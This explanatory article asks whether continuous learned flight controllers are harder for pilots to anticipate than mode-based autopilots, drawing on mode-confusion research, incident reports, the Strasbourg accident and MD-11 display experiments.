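# Are continuous learned flight controllers harder to anticipate than mode-based automation?

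## What are modes and learned policies, and what does anticipating them involve?

Conventional autopilots work in named modes, and pilots sometimes misjudge which mode is active or what it will do next. A controller trained to fly can instead turn sensor readings directly into control commands. Pilots then have no mode to misjudge, but they also lose the mode names that help them predict what the aircraft will do. The dispute is over which effect is larger.

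An autopilot steers an aircraft by moving its control surfaces. In an airliner it is part of a flight guidance system that also includes automatic thrust control and the flight director, a cue on the main display that shows a pilot flying by hand where to steer. The pilot gives the system instructions, such as an altitude or heading, and then supervises it. Supervision depends on anticipation, because a pilot must expect certain behavior from the aircraft to notice early when it does something different.

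### Modes, targets and transitions

A mode is a discrete state of the automation that determines how it responds to given inputs. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) defines a mode similarly, as a system configuration that corresponds to one behaviour or a set of behaviours. In vertical speed mode, for instance, the autopilot adjusts the aircraft's pitch to keep a chosen rate of climb or descent, while in altitude hold mode it adjusts the pitch to hold a height. Both modes use the same sensors and elevator, and differ only in the rule that connects them.

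Most modes work towards a target value, such as a descent of 1,500 feet per minute or an altitude of 5,000 feet. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, studied pilots' reports of unexpected autopilot behaviour and concluded that training should cover four things about each mode: what it controls, where it gets its data, where it gets its targets, and what it does on reaching the target. When a mode reaches its target, the autopilot often switches to another mode.

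In symbols, let x stand for everything the controller receives, including the targets, let u stand for its command, and let m stand for the active mode. Then

u = f_m(x)

and a separate rule picks the next m from the present one, the readings and whatever the pilot has just done. To predict the aircraft for more than a few seconds, a pilot needs some grasp of both rules.

A change of m is a mode transition. The pilot commands some transitions by pressing a button, and others happen automatically when a condition becomes true. In a less obvious kind, the pilot changes only a target value, and the new value triggers a change of mode. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) found this kind in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, when they mapped the vertical modes of one airliner's autopilot through extensive simulator flights. A mode waiting for its condition is "armed". A "reversion"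 is an automatic return to an earlier or default mode, which the FAA warns may be unexpected because the crew did not request it.

Pilots follow all this on the flight mode annunciator, the strip on the main display that names the active autopilot and thrust modes. The US airworthiness rule *Flight guidance system*, in the eCFR (the online federal code), requires an indication of the current mode, armed modes, transitions and reversions, and the position of a selector switch does not count as one. *Flight Director Modes*, from the avionics maker Garmin, describes one current system that shows armed modes in white and active ones in green. When an armed mode becomes active, its name moves to the active field and stays highlighted for ten seconds.

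Mode confusion occurs when a pilot is wrong about which mode is active or which will come next. An automation surprise occurs whenever automation does something its operator did not expect. This is the broader term, because a failed sensor can cause a surprise even when the pilot is right about every mode.

### Policies and how training produces them

A policy is the rule a controller uses to turn its inputs into a command. Mode logic is a policy in this broad sense. A learned policy differs in that training, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers in the rule.

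The rule is usually a neural network, a chain of layers that each multiply their inputs by adjustable weights, sum them and apply a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The behaviour comes from all the weights together, so normally no single weight controls, for example, levelling off. The network can be small. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, flew ten different quadrotors, from 32 g to 2.4 kg, with one network of 2,084 adjustable parameters that outputs motor commands directly.

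Reinforcement learning is a common way of setting the weights. The network flies, almost always in simulation at first, and a reward function scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that commands that led to high scores become more likely. Engineers shape the outcome through the reward and the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of situations included in training. For example, *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a network, trained in simulation, that maps filtered observations from a single camera directly to the actuators of a fixed-wing drone. The drone went on to intercept manoeuvring targets in real flight. None of these aircraft has a pilot on board to read an annunciator.

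A continuous policy, as the term is used from here on, is one that outputs commands over a continuous range and has no named modes:

u = π(x)

The learned policy has no subscript m and no separate rule for changing it. "Continuous" means that commands can take any value within a range, but they can still change abruptly.

### One descent, flown twice

Suppose a pilot flying at 8,000 ft has clearance to descend to 5,000 ft. The pilot sets 5,000 ft as the selected altitude and chooses a descent rate of 1,500 ft per minute.

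With mode logic, the descent begins in vertical speed mode, with altitude capture armed. The autopilot holds the descent rate, and for the moment the altitude has no influence on its commands. It does matter to the rule for changing modes. In the airliner that Degani and colleagues mapped, capture begins when

e + e′·|e′| / (2·N·g) = 0

where e is the height above the target, e′ is the rate at which that height is changing (negative in a descent), g is the acceleration of gravity and N is the acceleration allowed during the level-off, as a fraction of g. This is the ordinary formula for stopping distance, turned on its side. With N at a gentle 0.05, a descent of 1,500 feet per minute gives a distance of about 190 ft, so capture begins near 5,190 ft. At twice the descent rate the distance is four times as long, and capture begins near 5,780 ft.

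In altitude capture mode, the autopilot gradually raises the nose to reduce the descent rate, then switches to altitude hold. The system described in Garmin's *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)* (2026) makes this switch 50 ft from the selected altitude, or at 5,050 ft in this descent. The autopilot has then changed modes twice after a single selection by the pilot.

The descent also shows why the definition of a mode includes "the same inputs", since identical readings can lead to different commands in different modes. Suppose the aircraft is passing 5,150 ft and still descending at 1,500 feet per minute. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot makes no correction because the aircraft is descending at the selected rate. In capture mode, it commands nose up because, with 150 ft left, the gentle level-off allows only about 1,320 feet per minute.

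A single learned policy could also fly the same descent. *FALCON-S* (2026), a simulator and training suite for fixed-wing aircraft that fly close to the surface, includes an altitude-keeping task that can serve as an example. The network's inputs include the altitude error, the airspeed error, the pitch rate, the current elevator and throttle states and a commanded climb rate. It outputs one number for the elevator and one for the throttle. During training, the policy earns reward for staying near the commanded altitude and airspeed and for surviving each time step, and loses reward for abrupt commands near the target and for overshooting above it.

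A well-trained policy of this kind would probably fly much the same path, with a steady descent, a gradual level-off and then level flight. The same function π produces the whole path, so there is no altitude at which one rule stops and another starts. If the aircraft had an annunciator, it could show little more than "5,000".

However, *FALCON-S* clips its inputs, so the altitude error stays at its maximum value beyond a certain distance from the target. A network built this way might receive the same altitude error at 8,000 ft as at 7,000 ft, and altitude would then have no effect on its commands until the aircraft came closer. Until then, its behavior would look much like vertical speed mode to an observer.

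### Anticipation as three tasks

To anticipate a controller is to state correctly what it will do next, or what it would do in a described situation. Knowing what it is doing at present is the starting point for both, which gives three tasks that an experimenter can set and score:

1. Say what the controller is doing now.
2. Say what it will do next.
3. Say what it would do if something changed.

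The first two tasks correspond closely to the FAA's advice that annunciation should convey what the system is doing (the active modes), what it will be doing (the armed modes) and its targets. The third has a counterpart in the same guidance, where the FAA recommends mode information detailed enough for the crew to work out unambiguously the consequences of their interaction with the system.

The third task is the hardest to do by watching. Suppose the aircraft is passing 5,100 ft in capture mode when air traffic control asks for 6,000 ft. When the pilot dials in the new altitude, the Garmin autopilot reverts to pitch hold, with capture armed for 6,000 ft. Pitch hold keeps the nose where it is, according to Garmin's *Vertical Modes*, so the aircraft would not turn back up towards 6,000 ft until the pilot took further action. A pilot who knows the logic can predict this. With the learned policy,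 the altitude error changes from 100 ft above the target to 900 ft below it, and π returns a new command. A climb seems likely, but its steepness, and whether the aircraft would still climb at low speed or with ice on the wings, depend on what training included. The sure way to find out is to run the policy.

For a fair comparison, the answers being scored have to be about the aircraft, because if the correct answer to "what is it doing now?" is the name of a mode, no one can answer correctly for a controller without modes. An experimenter can check a prediction such as "The descent rate will fall below 1,000 feet per minute within the next 30 seconds" against either controller, and can check answers to what-if questions by replaying the flight in a simulator with the change made.

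Scoring behaviour also identifies pilots who know a mode's name but little else about it. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) traced mode problems to three causes: mistaking the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and not foreseeing the consequences of the next transition. Reading the annunciator correctly prevents only the first.

According to Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, an operator needs an accurate model of the machine's states and transitions, awareness of the events that trigger the transitions, and a way to track the current state in order to do well. A continuous policy has no designed set of states for such a model to describe, so its operator has to rely on a rougher model, perhaps "it goes to the altitude I set and slows down as it gets close". That may be good enough most of the time.

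### Four properties that need not go together

Controllers differ in four separate ways that arguments about "modes versus neural networks" tend to treat as one. A controller's rule can be discrete or continuous, and engineers can write it by hand or train it. The controller's behaviours may or may not have labels that the operator sees. The controller can also be memoryless or carry hidden state, which is anything it remembers that affects its behaviour and that the operator cannot see.

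Discrete logic can still produce smooth flight. The US rule in the eCFR allows a mode change to disturb the flight path only slightly, so a passenger may feel nothing. Conversely, a continuous policy can have a switching boundary, a set of situations where a small change in input produces a large change in command. The usual measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in command to change in input, and a small value means a smooth policy.

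Labels can be missing from discrete logic too. On the airliner in the NASA study by Degani and colleagues, the annunciator showed "vertical speed" both when the aircraft would level off at the selected altitude and when it would keep climbing or descending with no altitude limit. Some omissions are deliberate. The FAA sees no need to announce sub-modes that make no operational difference, such as the step from capturing a runway's radio beam to tracking it. Operators can also make up their own informal categories for behaviour that the designers left unlabelled.

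A controller without modes does not have to be a learned one. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) sets out a hand-written altitude law that has none. The law computes a desired flight path angle from the current altitude error and the error accumulated so far, each multiplied by a fixed gain. It is as continuous as any network, and an engineer can read from the formula that a larger error calls for a steeper path. (The two gains came from trial and error, so even here somebody tuned the numbers by watching what happened.)

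The accumulated error is a form of memory, and memory is found in every kind of controller. Andre and Degani describe a car's cruise control that Degani had set at 40 mph and then overridden with the accelerator for about ten miles. When he lifted his foot on an exit ramp, the car slowed to just under 40 and the cruise control took over again with a jolt. The switches looked the same whether the system was engaged or not, so knowing its logic completely would not have helped. Similarly, the effect of selecting a new altitude during the airliner's capture mode depends on the height at which capture began, and no display on board shows that height.

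A learned controller can get memory from its inputs or from its internal state. The network in *Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances* (2026) has no internal memory, but its 187 inputs include its previous thrust and rotation commands. The RAPTOR network is recurrent, meaning that part of its internal activity feeds back into the next step. This memory in effect identifies the sort of quadrotor being flown, so identical readings can lead to different motor commands. The policy is then more accurately written as u = π(x, z), where z is the memory. Displaying z in a useful form may be hard. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue that the memory of a recurrent policy tracks how the expected future score changes with the state of the system, a quantity with no obvious counterpart among cockpit instruments.

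| Controller | Rule | Labels | Origin | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner autopilot (Degani and colleagues) | Discrete modes | Partial | Hand-written | Height at which capture began |
| Altitude law (*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*) | Continuous | None | Hand-written | Accumulated error |
| Single-quadrotor teacher networks (Eschmann and colleagues) | Continuous | None | Learned | None |
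| Final quadrotor network (Eschmann and colleagues) | Continuous | None | Learned | Recurrent |

An argument about one of these properties may not apply to the others. The cruise control incident is evidence against hidden state, so it counts equally against a recurrent network and a badly designed set of modes. If labels turn out to help pilots, that alone is not a reason to prefer hand-written rules, because a designer might also add labels to a learned policy.

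## How do modes mislead pilots, and what would removing them prevent?

A pilot has to know which mode is active before acting, and the autopilot can change modes on its own. If mode confusion causes many of the surprises pilots get from automation, removing modes looks more promising than asking pilots to be more careful.

### A climb that did not stop

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA described one flight in which the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude, a case now known as "kill-the-capture". *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells the case in enough detail to follow every mode change.

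The MD-88 autopilot climbs in one of several pitch modes. Besides vertical speed mode, it has an airspeed mode, in which it climbs at whatever rate keeps the selected airspeed. In either mode, the autopilot stops climbing only if altitude capture is also armed.

The crew had levelled off at 2,100 ft after a missed approach when air traffic control cleared them to 5,000 ft. The events then ran as follows:

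1. The captain set 5,000 ft as the selected altitude, which armed altitude capture, and chose vertical speed mode at about 2,000 ft per minute.
2. Passing 4,000 ft, the captain pressed the airspeed button. The pitch mode changed to airspeed, and capture stayed armed.
3. Three seconds later, the autopilot switched itself to altitude capture mode to begin levelling off. This switch also disarmed capture, since its work had begun. On the annunciator, the "armed" field went blank and the pitch field showed the new mode.
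4. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 ft per minute. The autopilot left altitude capture mode and returned to vertical speed mode.

Capture was now neither active nor armed, so nothing in the autopilot would end the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 ft at about 4,000 ft per minute, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The captain pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 ft.

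If the captain had turned the wheel a quarter of a second earlier, the aircraft would have climbed faster and still levelled off at 5,000 ft. No pilot could have read the annunciator and decided not to turn the wheel in the tenth of a second available, but the blank field stayed in view for the rest of the climb, probably about ten seconds. The captain's explanation was wrong, because capture had armed correctly and turning the wheel had cancelled it.

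A continuous policy would receive the selected altitude as an input at every step, so turning the wheel could not remove that input. If the policy had been trained not to exceed the selected altitude at any rate of climb, the aircraft would have levelled off. The pilot's two requests would still conflict, because an aircraft cannot keep climbing at 4,000 ft per minute and stop gently at 5,000 ft. Mode logic resolves this conflict according to which mode is active, whereas a learned policy resolves it according to how rewards were balanced in training, and the pilot would need some idea of what the aircraft would do as a result.

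### Finding the surprise by calculation

Rushby asked whether a computer could have found this problem before any pilot encountered it. His method models the autopilot and a pilot's beliefs about it as two state machines, which are lists of discrete states and the events that cause moves between them. A program runs both machines through every possible sequence of events and stops when their states don't match.

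Modelling the autopilot here takes only two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. Modelling the pilot takes one, whether the pilot believes the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude. Rushby supposed that a pilot thinks the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs and capture determines whether the climb has a limit. The pilot would also expect capture, once armed, to stay in effect until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot cancels it. Such a pilot may well know that altitude capture mode exists, but regard it as a detail of how levelling off works.

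Let b be true when the pilot believes capture is on, let a be true when it is armed, and let m be the pitch mode. The belief matches the autopilot when

b = (a or m = altitude capture)

The program, a search tool from Stanford called Murφ, found a sequence that breaks this rule in 0.24 seconds. It is the captain's sequence with the inessential steps left out:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Aircraft will level off | Pilot expects it to level off |
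|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, explain the same result with diagrams. The pilot thinks of a single state, "capture active", where the autopilot has two, armed and capturing. Selecting vertical speed is harmless in the armed state but cancels the level-off in the capturing state. For the pilot, the same action in what seems to be the same situation can therefore have two outcomes. The software does what its designers specified, so it has no fault in the usual sense.

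Repairing the logic took three changes. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had analysed the case by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby made that change and ran the search again, which showed that pressing altitude hold during the climb would now disarm capture without the pilot expecting it. After he corrected this, the search showed that a second press of the capture button during the level-off would lead the pilot to think capture was off, while the aircraft went on levelling. Rushby then disabled the button in altitude capture mode, and the search found no more disagreements.

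He also tried a pilot who sometimes misremembered whether capture was armed. Errors reappeared at once, but they stopped mattering when he added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action.

These results help both sides of the dispute. Modes can interact in ways that specialists miss, even in a system that ended up with only seven states. Yet a few changed lines and a light removed the surprise and kept the modes. The search could also cover every case only because mode logic has a finite number of states, and Rushby left out exact altitudes and speeds to keep it that way. A neural network fed with continuous readings offers no such short list to search. (Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real MD-88, and the pilot's beliefs in it are a plausible guess that nobody measured.)

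### How common the surprises are

The MD-88 climb fits a pattern that Woods and Sarter (1998) describe in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. Drawing on their own studies, incident data and accident investigations, they concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator does not fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. In the climb, the autopilot changed mode by itself, the captain apparently did not know how that change affected capture, and the main sign of the change was a field going blank.

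Surveys suggest that automation commonly surprises pilots of such aircraft. In the 1980s, the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots whether the automation still surprised them. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft said it did. *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft* (Vakil and Hansman, 2000) reports that the survey had two rounds a year apart, with 166 and 133 pilots.

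Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put the same statement to pilots of the Boeing 737-300, and 67% agreed. In the same survey, 45% agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand. Some later papers, including Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, attribute the 67% to Airbus A320 pilots, but the pilots surveyed flew the 737. Experience with similar cockpits seems to help. Of the 104 pilots new to computerised cockpits, 72% were still being surprised, compared with 42% of the 19 who had flown one before.

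These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Only 135 of the 887 pilots who received the questionnaire returned it, and pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. Agreeing with the statement also doesn't show how often the surprises happen or whether a mode was involved.

More recent evidence is less precise but supports the same conclusion. Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022) surveyed Brazilian airline pilots, who found the vertical navigation modes the most confusing. They also cite a 2013 finding by a US government and industry group that mode confusion errors "continue to occur". NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports of safety problems from US pilots, warned in a 2018 bulletin that pilots may still be unaware of the current mode.

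### The Strasbourg accident

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into high ground on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew had apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 ft per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree path loses about 880 ft per minute, so the actual descent was nearly four times as fast.

The A320's control panel used the same dial to set a target in degrees in flight path angle mode and in hundreds of feet per minute in vertical speed mode. Only a decimal point and the mode names distinguished the two settings. The French investigators could not establish exactly what the crew had done. They thought the crew had probably confused the two modes, but a wrongly set target would also have explained the descent.

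Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, describe two earlier confusions of this kind, at Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990, which the crews caught in time.

The Strasbourg crash is probably the best-known example of modes misleading pilots, but a learned flight controller would not necessarily have prevented it. The panel's mode determined what the number meant before the autopilot received it as a target. A learned policy connected to the same panel would have received a target of 3,300 ft per minute and might have flown it just as accurately. A panel that accepted only angles would have removed this confusion, whatever was flying the aircraft. The benefit claimed for a policy without modes therefore depends on also removing modes from the pilot's controls, which is a separate design decision.

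The crash of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse in 1994 is better evidence against modes in the control law itself. Butler, Miller and colleagues report in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion* that, during a test flight with a simulated engine failure, the autopilot unexpectedly changed to its altitude capture mode, which lacked the pitch protection that all the other modes had. A learned controller that uses a single rule for the whole flight has no separate mode from which designers could omit a protection, but it could still behave badly in situations missing from its training.

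### What the incident reports count

Accidents are too few to show what share of automation problems comes from modes. Pilots' reports are more numerous, and the most quoted collection comes from an MIT team that searched the ASRS database for reports from 1990 to 1994. The team used search terms meant to find problems of mode awareness, including "mode", "capture", "arm" and "flight management system", and kept 184 of the 300 reports it found.

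Vakil and Hansman show the causes as a bar chart, and Feary and colleagues give them as percentages. The percentages add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the reports fell into more than one category. The last column of the table is an estimate of what would happen to each kind of problem if the pilot still set targets but neither the controller nor its panel had modes.

| Category | Share of the 184 reports | Without modes |
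|---|---|---|
| Pilot mistakes in entering the flight plan | 46% | Would remain |
| Failures, such as database or hardware faults | 34% | Would remain |
| Mode transition missed or not anticipated | 20% | Would disappear |
| Insufficient knowledge of the avionics | 18% | Would change |
| Poor coordination between crew members | 14% | Would remain |

Even in a collection gathered by searching for mode problems, only about one report in five involved a missed or unanticipated transition. Pilots with no modes to learn would also avoid some of the errors in the knowledge category, but they would have to learn how the new controller behaves. Eliminating every report in either category would reduce the total by 38% if no report belonged to both.

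The counts have biases of their own. Vakil and Hansman suggest that data-entry mistakes may be overrepresented, since a single typing error can be enough to prompt a report. Errors in altitude may be too, because controllers' radar measures height more precisely than position. Problems of vertical path or speed made up 62.7% of the reports. (Aviation Week's *Incidents Reveal Mode Confusion* gave 74%, perhaps because it sorted the reports into vertical and horizontal and had no place for those that were both.)

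Mode confusion could easily be underreported. An accident analysis from MITRE, a US research organisation, quotes a study that found a lack of mode awareness in only 6% of reports. The study's explanation was that people struggle to report something they were not aware of.

A later collection of reports gives an even smaller figure for modes, partly because of how the reports were coded. Trippe and Mauro found 234 surprises in airline pilots' reports from 2012 and classed only ten (4.3%) as unexpected mode changes. They used that category when the operation of the automation was itself the surprise. If the automation had taken the aircraft off its altitude or course, they classed the case as a deviation. They would have counted the MD-88 climb as an altitude problem, and some of the 33 altitude deviations and 48 vertical path deviations they found may have begun in the same way.

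They could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. In 140 of these, or 66%, the trigger was an error by the pilots in operating the system, and in 73 of the 140, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. Pilots would still have to enter targets into a controller without modes, under the same pressure to do so quickly.

### Errors that need modes and errors that do not

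Butler and colleagues cite six design features that Leveson and others identified as past causes of mode confusion. Three of them require modes: inputs that mean different things in different modes, mode changes that the operator did not directly command, and behaviour that differs from one mode to another. Any automation, including a neural network, can have the other three: limits on the operator's authority, unintended side effects and a lack of feedback.

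The 737 pilots' accounts, collected by Sarter and Woods, include clear examples of problems that can only occur with modes. Pilots made 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. Most often, the autopilot had left vertical speed mode because the selected rate of climb or descent was taking the airspeed out of its permitted range, and the rate could then change dramatically. A continuous policy would also have to abandon the selected rate to protect the airspeed. It could do so gradually, but the pilot might be just as surprised.

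In six other reports, pilots knew which mode was active but could not get out of it. In one, the aircraft had begun following the radio beams down to the runway when air traffic control asked the crew to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left. Neither altitude hold nor heading select would engage, and the crew finally switched off all the automation. A controller that always accepts a new altitude and heading would not create this problem. That is a fair argument for removing modes, although the problem is not strictly mode confusion.

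Another 54 reports were about entering data. Pilots were flying with three slightly different versions of the software, which required the same altitude restriction to be typed in different ways, and mistakes produced an "invalid entry" message with no explanation of what was wrong. This inflated the count, but data entry was the largest category in the MIT collection, and such mistakes have nothing to do with the flight control law.

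Removing modes might also leave errors that involve no typing mistake. One 737 crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 ft, but air traffic control stopped their climb at 29,000 ft, and they did not update the cruise altitude in the flight management computer. Later, with vertical navigation engaged as they intended, the aircraft reached the displayed point for starting its descent but stayed level, and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew started the descent themselves, the computer commanded a descent rate of 6,000 ft per minute to get back to the planned path. The crew were right about the mode throughout, but the outdated cruise altitude caused the surprise. A learned policy that used the same altitude as an input could go wrong for the same reason.

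Vertical navigation drew more reports than any other subject. In 25 of these reports, pilots could not follow how the system calculated its vertical path, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what it did to stay on that path. Removing mode names would not help these pilots. A learned policy might make their difficulty worse, because its calculation is harder to explain than the one they already could not follow.

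Crews tend to discover a surprise late, however it begins. Woods and Sarter found that pilots usually notice a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, and seldom from the displays that show the automation's state. In 64% of the surprises in the 2012 reports, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed, and air traffic controllers spotted 63% of the course deviations before the pilots did.

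This evidence comes almost entirely from occasions when the annunciator failed to warn pilots. A pilot who reads "altitude capture" in time and leaves the vertical speed wheel alone has no incident to report. The many failures therefore don't show that pilots would lose little if the annunciator had no modes to name.

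## Do mode labels help pilots predict what the aircraft will do?

Measuring how much the annunciator helps requires an experiment in which pilots predict the same flight from different labels. Researchers from NASA, industry and universities ran one in the 1990s with the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, an airliner whose display labels covered only part of what its automation did.

### What the MD-11 display left unnamed

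MD-11 pilots can hand the climb, cruise and descent over to the flight management computer by engaging PROF, short for "profile". PROF compares the aircraft's position with the planned vertical path, then selects an altitude target, a speed target and a way of reaching them. The software contains 289 rules for making these selections, according to Feary and colleagues. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) reports that the pilots' training material documented fewer than half of the rules.

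The annunciator showed the targets and two words for the means of control, but not which rule had applied. PITCH meant the autopilot was raising or lowering the nose to hold the speed, and IDLE meant the engines were at idle thrust. The layout came from older aircraft such as the DC-10 and the Boeing 727, in which the pilot chose the targets and so knew the reason for them. On the MD-11 the computer chose the targets, but the display still showed only the results.

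PITCH with IDLE therefore stood for more than three different behaviours. One of them, which the designers called LATE DESCENT, occurs when the aircraft has to fly past the point where it should have started down. The aircraft is then above the most efficient path. To get back to it quickly, the computer lowers the nose with the engines at idle and lets the aircraft accelerate to about 10 knots below the maximum permitted speed.

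Another behaviour, DESCENT OVERSPEED, applies when the planned path was too steep to begin with. The computer holds the normal descent speed and lets the aircraft drift above the path. The path becomes shallower lower down, so the aircraft eventually meets it again.

| Behaviour | Existing display | Experimental display |
|---|---|---|
| Late descent | 355 PITCH, IDLE 14000 | 355, LATE DESCENT 14000 |
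| Descent overspeed | 340 PITCH, IDLE 14000 | 340, DESCENT OVERSPEED 14000 |

On the existing display, the only difference is 15 knots in the speed target. The pilot needs more information than that because an aircraft in a late descent is more likely to miss an altitude restriction at the next waypoint, and its extra speed may surprise the pilot. By the definition of a mode used here, these are two modes with the same name. In the notation u = f_m(x), the display shows the control rule f but not the rule that chose the targets in x.

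Pilots still relied on the annunciator. Feary's team surveyed 203 MD-11 pilots, and about 93% said they always or usually used it to determine what the vertical guidance was doing. Only 23% thought they needed no further training in how to read it.

The labels for the simpler modes that pilots select by hand also leave some behaviour unspecified. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, draws on the code of a modern autopilot to define each behaviour as a combination of five outputs: three targets (altitude, speed and vertical speed) and two control rules (thrust and pitch). The listed options would give 324 combinations, but the autopilot allows only some of them. The annunciation THRUST with V/S did not show whether the aircraft would level off at the assigned altitude, the same ambiguity that Degani and colleagues had mapped.

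One proposed remedy is a training program that labels each control on a simulated panel with what it would do at that moment. The labels change as the aircraft moves, and the program gradually removes them as the pilot improves. A test of the program had been planned but not yet run.

### Naming behaviour instead of control

Feary's team replaced the display's two control words with one of eight behaviour names: climb, cruise, descent, early descent, late descent, descent overspeed, and level-offs at an intermediate altitude in the climb or the descent. They expected the names to help pilots predict the next behaviour from the current one, because flights usually go through these behaviours in a familiar order.

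The researchers assigned 27 MD-11 pilots at random to three groups of nine. The first group flew with the existing display and no extra preparation. The second spent up to two hours the night before on a laptop course about the vertical guidance logic, including how to infer the aircraft's behaviour from the existing display. The third took the same course, illustrated with the new display, and then flew with that display.

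Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle and kept PROF engaged for as long as possible. The experimenter stopped the simulator eight times, leaving the instruments visible. On a paper form, the pilot picked answers about the aircraft's behaviour and the sources of its speed and altitude targets. The questions covered both that moment and the time after a coming event, such as a clearance to climb from 19,000 to 31,000 ft, except at one stop, where they covered only the coming event. The pilot also moved sliding scales to show what they expected the annunciator to read after the event.

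| What pilots had to identify | New display and training | Training only | Neither | Significant difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next annunciation | 91% | 86% | 79% | Yes |
| Current behaviour | 83% | 70% | 60% | Yes |
| Next behaviour | 78% | 75% | 60% | No |
| Source of next altitude target | 96% | 79% | 64% | Yes |
| Source of next speed target | 76% | 78% | 60% | No |

The percentages for current behaviour are too low because the researchers divided the scores by eight stops but asked the question at only seven. The correct figures are about 95%, 79% and 68%, which leaves the groups in the same order.

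The researchers emphasised the result in the first row, but it is hard to interpret because the groups used different answer scales. Pilots with the new display chose one plain English name for the next behaviour, while the others chose two control words. The score with the new display may be higher partly because the name was easier to guess. The control words could be hard to predict. At one stop in the cruise, only one of the nine untrained pilots chose the right word for how the autopilot would control speed next, compared with six of the nine who had taken the course and used the same display.

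The paper form is a fairer test because every group filled in the same one. Training alone raised scores for predicting the aircraft's next behaviour by 15 percentage points, and the new display added only three more. Neither gain is reliable with nine pilots in each group, but the figures suggest that knowing the mode logic helped pilots predict behaviour more than seeing the mode name did.

The behaviour name on the new display helped pilots recognise what the aircraft was doing. At the stop during a late descent, eight of the nine pilots with the display identified the current behaviour, compared with four of the nine who had only taken the course and five of the nine with neither. The course helped pilots work out what would follow. Six of nine pilots in each trained group identified the source of the next speed target, compared with one of nine in the untrained group.

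Even the lead in recognition should be discounted somewhat, because the answer form used the same behaviour names as the new display, so pilots with that display could copy the current behaviour from the screen. A pilot can also read "late descent" correctly without knowing what the aircraft does during one. At the last stop, only four of the nine pilots with the new display could name the next behaviour, compared with one of nine in each of the other groups.

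The effect of the names alone is also unknown, because no group used the new display without the training. The report's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the display group was significantly better than the training group at describing what would come next. By chance, pilots with the new display also had less experience on the MD-11, averaging 604 hours, compared with 1,022 for the training group and 1,672 for the untrained group. If experience helps, the imbalance would have made the new display look less useful than it was.

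### Showing where the aircraft will go

Even when a label names the aircraft's behaviour, the pilot still has to work out the flight path. *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, 1996) describes tests at MIT of a display that also drew the path. It showed the aircraft from the side, with altitude on the vertical axis and distance on the horizontal. A magenta line marked the programmed path and a green line marked the predicted one. The names of the current and expected modes appeared along the top.

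To draw the green line, the computer projected the aircraft's current motion forward until it reached a target, such as the selected altitude, or until the speed would pass a safety limit. It then drew the next part using the rules of the mode that would take over at that point. If the autopilot was going to stop holding a selected rate of climb to keep the airspeed within limits, the pilot could see a bend in the line, marked with a yellow circle, well before the change happened.

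Eight airline pilots monitored the automation while the researcher flew and sometimes made deliberate mistakes. The pilots faced seven kinds of problem both with and without the display, in different locations so that they wouldn't recognise the repeats. A third of the flights had no problem. The pilots pressed a button and spoke whenever something concerned them, and a side task kept them about as busy as they would be in a real cockpit.

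The display helped most when the pilot would otherwise have had to calculate ahead. In one scenario, air traffic control ordered an immediate descent to 17,000 ft, and the steep descent was going to take the aircraft past its speed limit. Pilots with the display reported this 40.3 seconds sooner on average. In another, air traffic control asked for a rate of climb that the aircraft couldn't sustain, and pilots with the display foresaw the loss of speed 60.6 seconds sooner. Several also worked out from the display how far the aircraft would miss its altitude restriction. These were the only two scenarios in which the improvement reached 95% confidence.

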